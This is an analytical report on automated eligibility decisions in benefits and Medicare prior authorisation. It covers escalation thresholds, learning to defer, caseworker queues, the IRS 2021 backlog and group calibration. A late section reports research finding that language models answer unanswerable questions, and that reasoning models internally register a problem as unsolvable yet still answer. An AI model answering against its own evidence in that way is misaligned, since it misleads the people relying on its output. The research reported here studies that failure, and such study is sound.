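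A request can also fail without a clinician looking at it. Under the May 2026 version of CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide*, a company dismisses a request if required information, such as the patient's Medicare number, is missing or invalid, and nobody considers whether the patient needs the treatment. The doctor has to send a new request. If a doctor treats the patient before getting approval and doesn't supply the medical records within 45 days, Medicare denies the bill. The requirement for a clinician therefore protects patients with unusual cases better than patients with incomplete paperwork.

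Critics object most to the way the companies earn money. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives them a share of the savings from requests they refuse. CMS replies that the companies earn nothing from refusals overturned on appeal, receive only one payment per patient per service and bear the cost of every resubmission. It also audits their decisions and cuts their pay if the decisions are inaccurate or late. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for records of the pilot, found that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10%. The threat of an overturned refusal or expulsion from the pilot therefore probably matters more than the score.

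EFF's records show that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Medicare chose the services because it suspected overuse, so these totals don't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS took corrective action against Virtix over timeliness and operations, not the accuracy of its AI, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny* (2026).

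This kind of software can also fail by approving requests without checking them. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. That would protect patients from wrongful refusals. Despite this plan, doctors in Ohio complained in March of waiting weeks for an answer.

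The pilot may also reduce treatment without refusing anyone. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a study in which use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with others. The researchers could not tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. Some patients and doctors may have given up on the paperwork. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, the Oklahoma cattle farmer Bill Curry describes making two round trips, ten hours of driving in all, to get one injection. His clinic then wanted him to return to fill out a form, and he hasn't gone.

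Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, says it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it, but by July no court had halted it, according to National Law Review.

### Debts, hidden waits and suspicion

If software wrongly grants Carmen $200 a month and the state discovers the mistake after ten months, she may owe $2,000 that she has already spent on food. The amounts can be much larger for survivors of veterans. The inspectors' best estimates average about $16,000 per faulty grant, including underpayments. Their review doesn't say whether VA asked any family to repay.

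The longer an error goes unnoticed, the larger the debt becomes. The inspectors first briefed officials in March 2025, so a wrong monthly payment that began in September 2023 could have continued for 18 months by then. An agency that uses approve-only automation could ask staff to check a random sample of new grants within the first month. It could also write off the debt if the applicant told the truth and the mistake was in the software.

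People with unusual applications may wait longer under this design, especially if the agency cuts staff as the software takes over the clear cases, and the average wait can hide the delay. Suppose everyone used to wait 60 days. The agency then approves 60% of applications in two days, while the other 40% take 90 days. The average wait falls to about 37 days, although four applicants in ten wait a month longer than before. VA announced in 2025 that improvements to its automation had helped staff process more than 1,000 survivor payments or adjustments a day. A total like this doesn't show what happened to the difficult claims, so an agency should report waiting times separately for the applications it sends to staff.

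Caseworkers may also come to see the lack of software approval as a sign that something is wrong with an application. They would be partly right, because the applicants left for them are less likely to qualify than applicants overall, but most of them may still qualify. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants qualify, and the software approves 600 of those 900 and nobody else. Of the 400 applicants left for caseworkers, 300 qualify, or 75%, compared with 90% of all applicants.

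A caseworker can learn more from the reason for the escalation. If 80 of the 400 are in the queue only because a scanner couldn't read their documents, and bad scans are equally common among people who qualify and people who don't, then 90% of those 80 qualify. When the screen displays "document unreadable", the caseworker knows she needs to read the document, whereas "not approved" alone can make her suspicious of the applicant without showing her what to check.

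Figures from the Medicare pilot in Texas suggest that the lack of an initial approval can be misleading. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article critical of the pilot, reports that the company there, Cohere Health, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) cites a Washington Post analysis which found that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. If both percentages refer to the same requests, nearly six in ten of those not approved at first were approved later. Some doctors may have sent better records later, so the software wasn't necessarily wrong to hold those requests back. But a reviewer who assumed they would probably be refused would have been wrong in most cases.

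An agency can add some randomly chosen clear cases to the queue so that a caseworker can't assume every file in front of her has failed a test. The agency can also use her decisions on the clear files to check the software's approvals. If the agency in the example added 60 of its 600 clear cases, it would lose 30 of the 300 hours it had saved.

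## Setting the escalation threshold with limited staff

Caseworkers have limited time, so an agency has to decide which doubts are worth reviewing. One way is to assign a monetary value to each kind of mistake and to the review. The agency then escalates a file only if the review costs less than the mistakes it is likely to prevent.

### Deriving the two limits

In this calculation, *p* is the probability that the applicant qualifies, *D* is the cost of a wrongful denial, *A* is the cost of a wrongful approval and *r* is the cost of a review. An automatic denial is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pD*. An automatic approval is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If caseworkers never make mistakes, a review always costs *r*. The cheapest choice is therefore to:

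- deny automatically if *p* is below *r*/*D*
- approve automatically if *p* is above 1 − *r*/*A*
- escalate if *p* lies between these limits.

Suppose Carmen would need ten months to overturn a wrongful denial of her $200 monthly benefit, so *D* is $2,000. The agency usually discovers a wrongful approval after five months, so *A* is $1,000, and a review costs $50. The limits are 50/2,000 = 0.025 and 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. If the software gives Carmen a 0.90 probability of being eligible, approving her has an expected cost of $100 and denying her $1,800, so the $50 review is the cheapest option.

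If a review costs $200, the limits move to 0.10 and 0.80, and the software approves Carmen without a review. The limits meet when the cost of a review, *r*, equals *AD*/(*A* + *D*), which is about $667 here. Above that cost, escalation is never worth the money, and the software approves everyone whose probability is above one third and denies the rest.

Approve-only automation sets the lower limit to zero, as if *D* were infinite. On these figures, reviewing the applicants least likely to qualify costs more than it saves. Reviewing 100 files with a probability of 0.01 costs $5,000 and prevents, on average, one wrongful denial worth $2,000. But this assumes that *p* is right, and *p* can be badly wrong for people who differ from most past applicants. An agency that doubts its model's lowest probabilities has a good reason to have a caseworker review those files anyway.

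### Allowing for caseworkers' mistakes

Caseworkers also make mistakes. If their error rate is *e* for both eligible and ineligible applicants, the expected cost of a review rises to *r* + *e*[*pD* + (1 − *p*)*A*]. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula. Review then has a lower expected cost than either automatic decision when *p* is between a lower limit of (*r* + *eA*)/[(1 − *e*)*D* + *eA*] and an upper limit of 1 − (*r* + *eD*)/[(1 − *e*)*A* + *eD*].

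| Cost of a review | Caseworkers' error rate | Deny automatically below | Approve automatically above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0% | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| $50 | 5% | 0.051 | 0.86 |
| $50 | 10% | 0.079 | 0.77 |
| $200 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| $200 | 10% | 0.16 | 0.64 |

If caseworkers make errors 10% of the time, a $50 review of Carmen's file has an expected cost of $240, because the caseworker might wrongly refuse her. Approving her automatically costs $100. The review would help her if caseworkers made no errors, but at this error rate it puts her at greater risk than the software does.

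Yu and colleagues also prove that sending a group of cases to reviewers raises overall accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the software would have been on those cases. If the software would decide 80% of the escalated files correctly, caseworkers who get 75% of them right make the results worse. The software's accuracy on all applications is the wrong comparison, since it usually does better on the easy files it doesn't escalate. Accuracy also counts wrongful denials and wrongful approvals equally, so a caseworker slightly less accurate than the software could still be worth having if she prevents many wrongful denials, even though she adds a slightly larger number of wrongful approvals.

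### Who decides what a wrongful denial costs

A programmer can calculate the limits, but setting *D* requires a value judgement. The $2,000 counts only the benefit Carmen misses. It leaves out the rent deposit she spends on food, and it would be the same for someone with $50,000 in the bank.

Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 0.05 probability of qualifying, so 50 of them qualify, and caseworkers err 10% of the time. If *D*, the cost of a wrongful denial, is $2,000, denying everyone automatically costs $100,000. Reviewing everyone costs $155,000: $50,000 in staff time, $10,000 for five wrongful denials and $95,000 for 95 wrongful approvals. The software therefore denies all 1,000 applicants, including the 50 who qualify. If *D* is $5,000, automatic denial costs $250,000 and review costs $170,000, so a caseworker reviews every application.

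Raising *D* to $5,000 also lowers the upper limit from 0.77 to 0.61, because caseworkers' wrongful denials now cost more and the software can avoid them by approving more people itself. If caseworkers made no mistakes, the upper limit would not depend on *D*.

Officials set *D* whenever they choose a threshold, even if they never discuss it. If an agency automatically denies everyone below 0.10 and a perfect review costs $50, it is treating a wrongful denial as a $500 loss. An auditor can calculate this figure by dividing the cost of a review by the threshold. A state that cared only about its SNAP payment error rate, which leaves out wrongful denials, would set *D* at zero.

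Someone responsible for the benefit, not the supplier who configures the software, should therefore choose *D* and make the choice public. Nobody can measure *D* exactly, but the agency can test a range of values. Yu and colleagues call their weights illustrative and vary the weight of the worse mistake from 1 to 500 times that of a review. If the limits hardly change across the range that officials find reasonable, the officials don't need to agree on one value.

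### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of software declining to decide is much older than its use in benefits. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the cost-based version to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best strategy when the true probabilities are known and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. Here "rejecting" a case means leaving it undecided, not refusing the applicant.

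Chow's rule is the earlier calculation with a loss of 1 for either mistake and *c* for a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it as a "no" when the probability *p* is below *c*, a "yes" when it is above 1 − *c*, and a rejection in between. If *c* is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a "yes" because both are above 0.8, so an error in *p* matters only if it puts the case on the wrong side of a limit. But *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, cautions that the rule is not appropriate when software estimates its confidence from data and the estimates are inexact. Every model an agency could buy works that way, so the agency has to check the probabilities against real outcomes before it relies on the limits.

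Chow's rule uses the same *c* for every case, but caseworkers judge some cases better than others. Learning to defer accounts for this by training the predictor together with a rule for handing cases over, which compares the software's expected error with the human's. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, credit Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with the foundations of this approach. Suppose the software has a 40% chance of being wrong about each of two files. One contains a handwritten letter that caseworkers misread 2% of the time, and the other contains a foreign pay record that they misjudge 35% of the time. Chow's rule treats the files alike, but learning to defer gives priority to the one with the letter, because a review cuts its error rate by 38 percentage points, compared with 5 for the pay record.

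Handing the whole decision to a caseworker can still waste what the software could contribute. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a medical example in which a model uses a patient's vital signs and a doctor can take an oral history. The vital signs narrow four possible answers to two, so the model alone is right half the time. With the doctor's finding as an added input, the model is always right. Many incomplete applications are similar. A caseworker could phone Carmen's former employer, enter the date her job ended and let the rules engine calculate the benefit. This would be faster and less error-prone than working out the award by hand.

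More elaborate methods don't necessarily cost less. Yu and colleagues tested several methods on software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon, using simulated reviewers. In the test, a missed warm day cost 100 times as much as a review. Chow's rule cost as much as 0.416 reviews a day, compared with 0.567 for a method that used six kinds of warning sign to predict the software's errors. The six-signal method was slightly better at ranking days by risk, but it sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule. Two methods adapted from learning to defer cost 1.05 and 1.31, more than the 1.0 it would cost to have a perfect expert check every day. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with 12 different predictors, and the six-signal method beat Chow's rule on only six.

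Results from one river can't settle the question for benefit agencies. But an agency that has two well-chosen limits and reliable probabilities should ask anyone selling a more complicated method to show that it does better on the agency's own cases.

### When staff can review only some of the files

The limits apply if the agency can buy as many reviews as it wants at price *r*, but it usually has a fixed staff. If the limits call for 100 reviews a day and caseworkers can do 60, the agency should review the files where a review saves the most. Yu and colleagues prove that, if every review takes the same time, reviewing cases in descending order of expected saving minimises the total cost, and each additional review saves no more than the one before. The table applies this ranking to the earlier figures, with perfect caseworkers.

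| Probability of qualifying | Cheaper automatic decision | Its expected cost | Saving from a $50 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Deny | $100 | $50 |
| 0.10 | Deny | $200 | $150 |
| 0.33 | Either | $667 | $617 |
| 0.50 | Approve | $500 | $450 |
| 0.80 | Approve | $200 | $150 |
| 0.90 | Approve | $100 | $50 |

Review is most valuable when an applicant's probability of being eligible is one third, rather than one half, where the software is least certain, because a wrongful denial costs twice as much as a wrongful approval. If the agency has enough staff only for reviews that save at least $150, its limits become 0.10 and 0.80, the same as if a review cost $200. Part of the burden of the staff shortage falls on applicants with probabilities between 0.025 and 0.10, whom the software now refuses without a review.

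Reviews also take different amounts of time. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) supports ranking cases by gain per unit of cost, which here means losses prevented per hour of review, although the ranking can go wrong near the cutoff if the agency must also meet a strict coverage target. A 90-minute review that prevents $450 of expected losses is worth $300 an hour, while a 30-minute review that prevents $250 is worth $500 an hour, so the shorter review ranks first. This ranking uses staff time efficiently, but unusual applications tend to take longest to review, so the agency should reserve some time for them or they may never reach the top of the list.

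A good ranking can help a small staff find many of the cases that most need review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by an estimate of how much bias had affected each one. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when the order was random. The top 1% alone contained half of the harmed candidates, so reviewing the next 4% of decisions found only about another 5% of them. The remaining 45% were ranked lower. These results don't show how well a similar ranking would work on benefit claims.

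*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models when a caseworker should override a standard rule if she can do so only a limited number of times in a given period. With one override left and two days to go, she should use it today only if the gain exceeds what she can expect from keeping it for tomorrow. She can use overrides early if most gains are similar, but should save some if a few cases matter far more than the rest, such as that of a family facing immediate danger.

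The researchers compared their model with homelessness records from St. Louis, where caseworkers choose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. Caseworkers overrode the standard rule in favour of a service more often when people had recently left it and freed places, and overrides peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. However, the researchers had to reconstruct the standard rule from past decisions, and they note that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the early peak. The records therefore don't establish that caseworkers plan ahead in the way the model recommends.

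*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) uses "budget" differently, to refer to expert consultations while developers train the system. Its method matched the accuracy of the standard method on benchmark datasets with less than 40% of the consultations, but this would not shorten a caseworker's queue once the system is in use.

### How a queue grows

Cases that caseworkers don't have time to review will wait unless the agency lets software decide them. If an office can review 60 cases a day, tomorrow's backlog is today's backlog plus the new cases minus 60, or zero if that is negative. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, gives this formula along with Little's law, under which the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases staff complete per day.

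The office can review 60 cases a day, so 57 escalations a day leave room for three more. A single day with 90 escalations leaves 30 cases unreviewed, and staff need ten ordinary days to clear them. With 66 escalations a day, the backlog grows by 6 every day. After 120 working days it reaches 720 cases, and a new case waits 12 working days for review.

Random variation makes it risky to plan for full capacity. If the office works like a single desk where both arrivals and review times vary at random, the standard queue formula gives an average wait of about a third of a day at 57 cases a day, one day at 59 and ten days at 59.9. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses the formula for several desks and also finds that waits grow without limit as the workload approaches capacity. It therefore requires an organisation to set its escalation rule and its staffing together.

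*SARC* also requires the system to block an action if no operator can review it in time. This default makes sense for an AI agent about to delete a database, but a benefit agency should not copy it, because applications would be denied when there weren't enough staff to review them.

The threshold calculation can include the cost of waiting. Suppose each working day of delay costs a qualified applicant $10. With a 12-day queue and caseworkers who make no mistakes, a review then costs $50 + $120*p*. The lower limit rises only from 0.025 to 0.027, but the upper limit falls from 0.95 to 0.85. People who don't qualify lose nothing by waiting, so a long queue is mainly a reason to approve more applications automatically and hardly a reason to refuse more.

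Each case sent to a caseworker also delays the cases behind it. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a paper on content moderation, weighs this delay against the loss from relying on the AI's decision. Saketos and colleagues calculate a threshold that changes with the backlog and the time remaining. They assume that the experts are always right and tested the method only on synthetic data and on mathematical and medical questions.

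If the escalation threshold moves with the backlog, an applicant could be refused because the office is busy. Someone with a 0.07 probability of being eligible might see a caseworker on a quiet Monday but, with the same facts, be refused automatically on a busy Thursday. An agency could prevent this by moving only the upper limit, above which applications are approved automatically. The backlog would then affect only who is approved without a review.

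### The American tax backlog of 2021

In 2020 and early 2021, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sent more than 300 million pandemic payments. People who had received less than they were due could claim the rest on their 2020 tax return as the Recovery Rebate Credit. An IRS program compared each claim with the agency's own figure. If the two differed, the program suspended the return and held the refund until a tax examiner recalculated the credit.

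By 27 May 2021 the program had flagged 11.2 million returns for this reason alone, according to *Processing of Recovery Rebate Credit Claims During the 2021 Filing Season* (2022), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). In the whole 2019 season, the IRS had sent the same unit 13.9 million returns for errors of every kind, according to Tax Notes' *TIGTA Recommends Improvements to IRS Error Resolution Processes* (2020). A new option to use 2019 earnings for certain credits added still more returns, and the unit was short of staff.

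The unit's queue was part of a larger backlog. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an IRS office that represents taxpayers, counted over 35 million individual and business returns awaiting manual work at the end of the filing season. Its *National Taxpayer Advocate's Introductory Remarks* (2021) lists 16.8 million unprocessed paper returns, 15.8 million suspended returns and 2.7 million amended returns. Some of the delayed refunds included a credit for low-paid workers worth up to $6,660. Only 3% of calls to the main line for individual taxpayers reached a person.

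The IRS also sent more than 11 million notices correcting credit claims, and in many cases it held the refund until the taxpayer replied in writing. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2022) estimates that this could add many months to the wait. According to an IRS summary of the problem, replies from taxpayers who disagreed went into the paper backlog. People who had already waited in one queue then had to wait in another to dispute the result.

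Examiners had resolved 5.6 million returns by late May and kept the computer's figure in 98.6% of them, changing about one figure for every 70 reviews. A single adult without children could receive at most $1,800 from the two credits. If every changed figure had been worth that much, letting the computer decide would have cost about $25 a return. A review in the earlier example cost twice that, not counting the harm from delayed refunds.

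That calculation assumes the examiner's figure was right, but it was often wrong. TIGTA traced 167,130 wrong credits to examiners and 11,797 to programming. The examiners' errors outnumber the roughly 80,000 returns on which they changed the computer's figure, so examiners probably also accepted some wrong figures from the computer. The 98.6% agreement between examiners and the program doesn't prove that the program was right, but it is strong evidence that manually reviewing every mismatch achieved little for its cost.

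As of 2 September 2021, the queue still held 512,132 returns with this error. TIGTA had recommended that the IRS apply the computer's figure automatically. The IRS disagreed at first and gave examiners a tool that guided them through each step, but they still had to correct every return themselves. The IRS later built an automated tool called FixERS.

TIGTA's *Results of the 2022 Filing Season* (2023) reports that by the end of September 2022, FixERS had resolved 12.89 million of the 12.92 million returns identified for it, usually within three days. According to an IRS news release, suspended returns fell from 15.8 million in May 2021 to 5.4 million a year later. FixERS handled only electronic returns, and TIGTA estimated that about 800,000 returns with similar errors were still waiting for an examiner. In total, 4.1 million paper returns for the 2021 tax year remained unprocessed.

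Fast processing doesn't protect someone whose record is misleading. The IRS denied the credit to 75,395 people because it had sent them the money on debit cards, which they had never activated. News outlets reported that many people threw such cards away because they didn't recognize them. The IRS records correctly showed that the payments had been issued, but these people hadn't received any usable money. A tool that relied only on those records would refuse them within three days. An exception for unactivated cards would catch these cases.

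In the same audit, TIGTA identified about 3.1 million people who appeared to qualify for the credit on the returns they had filed but had not claimed it, and recommended that the IRS pay them. The IRS refused, saying that it had publicised the credit and that taxpayers didn't have to claim it. It also declined to review nearly $598 million paid to people who appeared ineligible. The IRS put a lower value on correcting mistakes than its inspectors did, whether the correction would have benefited taxpayers or the budget.

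### Ways to reduce the wait

Hiring is the obvious answer when the escalated cases really need a caseworker. In the example with 66 escalations a day, raising capacity from 60 to 66 stops the backlog from growing but leaves the existing 720 cases in place. Clearing them within 60 working days requires a capacity of 78 a day, 30% more than the original 60. In 2022 the IRS hired 9,000 people and borrowed more than 2,400 from other departments, yet the unit that processes returns still struggled to meet its hiring goals. According to a report summarised in the IRS news release, the agency could have worked through the backlog if it had quickly spent some of the $1.5 billion Congress gave it in 2021.

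An agency with money for either staff or a better model shouldn't assume that the model is the better purchase. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two mathematically and in a case study, and finds that prediction is not always the most important part of an allocation system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that when models decide who gets scarce help, adding resources may serve the policy's goals better than changing who receives them.

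Giving priority to people in hardship helps those for whom waiting is most harmful and adds little to everyone else's wait. Suppose one case in ten is urgent and caseworkers always take those first. About 6.6 urgent cases arrive each day, and staff review them almost immediately. That leaves capacity for 53.4 of the 59.4 other cases that arrive each day, so the backlog still reaches 720 after 120 days. Everyone else waits about 13.5 days instead of 12. This is worthwhile if the agency can tell who is in hardship. Carmen could tick a box on the form to say she has no money for food, but if everyone who ticks it goes first, more people will tick it. The agency also needs a maximum wait, so that new urgent cases can't keep pushing an older file back.

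With provisional payment, the agency pays applicants who seem likely to qualify while their files are in the queue. A wait of 12 working days is roughly half a month, so the agency would pay each of the 720 people about $100, or $72,000 in total. If three quarters of them qualify, $18,000 goes to people who don't. That may be acceptable, but only if applicants know whether they will have to repay the money. The pandemic payments were a kind of provisional payment that people did not have to return if they received too much.

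The IRS case also shows that provisional payments can create a queue when they are meant to reduce one. The agency had a record of what it had paid, so it could have calculated each balance itself and asked only those who disagreed to respond. A benefit agency that makes provisional payments should settle the difference from its own records, without making people apply again.

Of these remedies, only repairing the rule behind needless escalations reduces the work itself. If a faulty rule produces 12 of the office's 66 daily cases, removing it leaves 54, and the same staff can clear the backlog of 720 in 120 working days. To find such a rule, the agency has to record which condition sent each file to a caseworker and whether the caseworker changed the result. On the earlier figures, a rule is worth keeping if at least 2.5% of the decisions it catches would have been wrong when it catches only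 denials, or at least 5% when it catches only approvals.

A queue can shrink because applicants have to fix problems themselves, even if the agency hasn't repaired the rule. For the 2022 season, the IRS began rejecting electronic returns that lacked a form needed for a health insurance credit, which greatly reduced the number sent to examiners. Taxpayers could no longer overlook the missing form, but they had to deal with it before the IRS would accept their returns. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *2022 arc report card* (2023) quotes a plan to expand FixERS from 6 error codes to 21, but not to every code, because some involve missing forms, omitted information or other irregularities that an examiner needs to resolve. Automating the routine mismatches should therefore free staff for incomplete and unusual returns, provided the agency doesn't cut staff as soon as the queue shrinks.

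## Why unusual applications can escape the threshold

A threshold on a model's confidence protects an applicant only if the confidence falls when the model is likely to be wrong. The cost-based limits in the previous section depend on this. If the software misjudges Carmen Ortiz Bello's application but reports a confidence of 0.97, her file never reaches a caseworker, even when caseworkers have time to review it.

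### Calibration overall and by group

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its predictions are right. To check it, an agency can take all the decisions with a confidence near 0.9 and count the correct ones. If about 90% are correct, the model is well calibrated at that level. But this is an average, and the model can be much less accurate for a small group of applications without changing it noticeably.

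Suppose the software decides 10,000 cases, attaches a confidence of 0.966 to each, and escalates only those below 0.95.

| | Cases | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 98% | 190 |
| Unusual | 500 | 70% | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 96.6% | 340 |

Overall the calibration is perfect, and every case passes the threshold. Yet the unusual 5% of cases account for 150 of the 340 errors, and applicants in that group are 15 times as likely as other applicants to get a wrong decision. A check of 200 random files would include about ten unusual ones and find about seven errors, three of them in the unusual files, and most reviewers would not see a pattern in that.

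A model that gave the ordinary cases confidence scores of 0.98 and the unusual ones 0.70 would be just as well calibrated overall, but with the same threshold, only the 500 unusual cases would go to caseworkers. An agency therefore has to check calibration separately for each group it is worried about, using enough files from that group.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising the threshold never makes the decisions left to the software less accurate if, and only if, no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it. An agency can test this by sorting old files into bands by score and comparing their accuracy. Doku did so with software that assigned 10,000 hospital patients to types of care, and accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest band to 94% in the highest. Even when the condition holds for all cases together, it can fail within one group.

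### How the score goes wrong

Designers fit a model to reduce its errors over all past cases, so a rare group has little influence on it. If only five of 100,000 training files came from caterers without an address, the model's prediction for Carmen has to be based on her resemblance to other people. The model may apply a pattern that works for office workers, with a level of confidence that is justified only for them.

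A model can also have plenty of data that no longer applies. Doku tested predictions of film ratings, withholding those based on the fewest past ratings. For new users, withholding 25% of the predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For ratings made after the training period, withholding 10% reduced it from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it above the original error, to 1.035. The number of past ratings helped identify where data were scarce, but not where tastes had changed. A benefits model with thousands of files from before a change in the law could give wrong predictions with high confidence for the same reason.

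Missing values cause a different problem. Many models need a number in every field, so programmers replace a blank with the average. If Carmen leaves the rent field empty and the program enters the average of $900, her file looks as ordinary as possible on this point, even though the agency knows nothing about her rent.

A model's confidence also depends on the figures it receives. If document-reading software records the $1,200 on Carmen's pay stub as $12,000, the eligibility model can rate her as almost certainly over the income limit, which would be correct for someone who did earn $12,000. Fixed rules have the same weakness. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs' survivor-claims software granted a claim after treating two different diagnoses as one.

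The hardest errors to find are those a model learns from past decisions. Suppose an agency used to refuse people without an address because they didn't answer its letters. A model trained on those files learns to predict refusal for such people. If the agency compares the predictions with its old decisions, the calibration looks excellent, because the model correctly predicts what the agency did. To find out who qualified, caseworkers would have to decide some of the files again.

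### Abstention can widen the gap

In a benefits office, abstention (also called the reject option) means escalating an application to a caseworker. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention can help some groups far more than others. They trained models on five datasets of images and text, each with a clue that usually pointed to the right answer but sometimes misled, and gradually raised the confidence threshold.

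Average accuracy improved on all five tests. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where negation words were the misleading clue, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst when the model abstained on half the cases. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a test of recognising hair colour in photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

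Escalating low-confidence cases can make the remaining automatic decisions less accurate for a group when the software makes many high-confidence errors on that group. Suppose the software gets 70 of 100 unusual cases right, 40 with low confidence and 30 with high. Of its 30 errors, 5 have low confidence and 25 have high. A threshold that escalates all 45 low-confidence cases leaves 55 automatic decisions, of which 30 are right. Accuracy among the automatic decisions falls from 70% to about 55%, and caseworkers spend most of their time on cases the software had got right.

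For one of the five datasets, the software had to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. A benefits model could make a similar mistake if it learned to recognise people who already receive another benefit.

Jones and colleagues also tried a training method that aims for similar accuracy in every group. With those models, abstention improved accuracy for each group. But the method needs group labels in the training data, and an agency may not have recorded who was homeless or had irregular pay. The researchers chose their datasets, which came from outside public administration, because they contained misleading clues. The results therefore show what can happen, but not how often it happens in benefit systems.

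### Language models that should say "I don't know"

Language models can abstain by saying that they can't answer. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested whether three models do so when a document doesn't support an answer. They took questions about long documents and made some unanswerable by hiding pages, corrupting figures or adding contradictory captions. This part of the test had 837 answerable and 689 unanswerable questions. They also ran it with a prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers.

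| Model | Abstained when unanswerable, standard prompt | With warning | Correct when answerable, standard prompt | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

The warning reduced correct answers only slightly, so an agency that leaves out such an instruction gives up protection for little gain. Even with the warning, the models answered between 29% and 62% of the unanswerable questions. Adding a second copy of Claude to check the first raised the abstention rate to 94.3%, but lowered the share of answerable questions answered correctly to 45.4%. In a benefits office, many of those lost answers would lead to caseworkers reviewing applications unnecessarily.

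How often the model abstained also depended on the kind of defect. In a more detailed test, Claude with the warning abstained in 86% of cases when the evidence was missing, but in only 38% when the document contradicted itself. If this carries over to benefit files, a model would usually notice that Carmen's pay stub is missing, but would often pick one figure when two pay stubs disagree.

Other research helps explain why models tend to answer rather than abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that guessing is always the better choice if a scoring rule treats mistakes and abstentions alike. Madhusudhan and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that training models to reason through a problem before answering makes them worse at abstaining, and that larger models are hardly any better at it than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err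 Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, yet still answer it.

A model that declines more questions isn't necessarily better at choosing which ones to decline. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), 13 models answered questions about medical reports. When the researchers added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, the models declined 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. For 76% of these, the earlier answer had scored at least 0.5 out of 1 for how closely it matched the correct answer. On average, the answers the models stopped giving had been only slightly worse than those they kept giving, and the difference could be due to chance.

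Handwriting makes errors more likely. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché et al., 2026) tested 17 models on handwritten South African maternity forms, 49 of them real. The best models reached about 85% accuracy on fields with a fixed list of answers. GPT-5.4 invented values least often, at a rate of 6%. When a model couldn't interpret a field, it left the field blank, guessed or invented something, without flagging the problem. On typed American government forms, the best model in *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai et al., 2026) got 98% of fields right and 82.8% of documents entirely right. If an application depends on 11 fields and the software reads each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of applications will be free of errors.

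Asking a model how confident it is has given mixed results. In the document test by Madhusudhan and colleagues, GPT-5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as an abstention. This raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 2% to 59%, although they had chosen the cutoff using the same test data. The method worked badly for reading invoices and order forms. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs of one correct and one incorrect field, and the correct field had the higher stated confidence only 55% to 74% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 267 invoice fields, of which it got 27% wrong. At a cutoff of 0.5, its stated confidence let practically all of them through.

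### Missing fields and unfamiliar cases

The simplest remedy is a rule that sends an application to a caseworker if it leaves blank any field needed for the decision. The rule needs no confidence score, but it has to run before the program fills the blank with an average. Suppose that 100 of the 500 unusual cases in the earlier example and 200 of the ordinary ones have such a blank. If these applications have the same error rate as the others in their group, the 300 sent for review will contain about 34 of the 340 errors.

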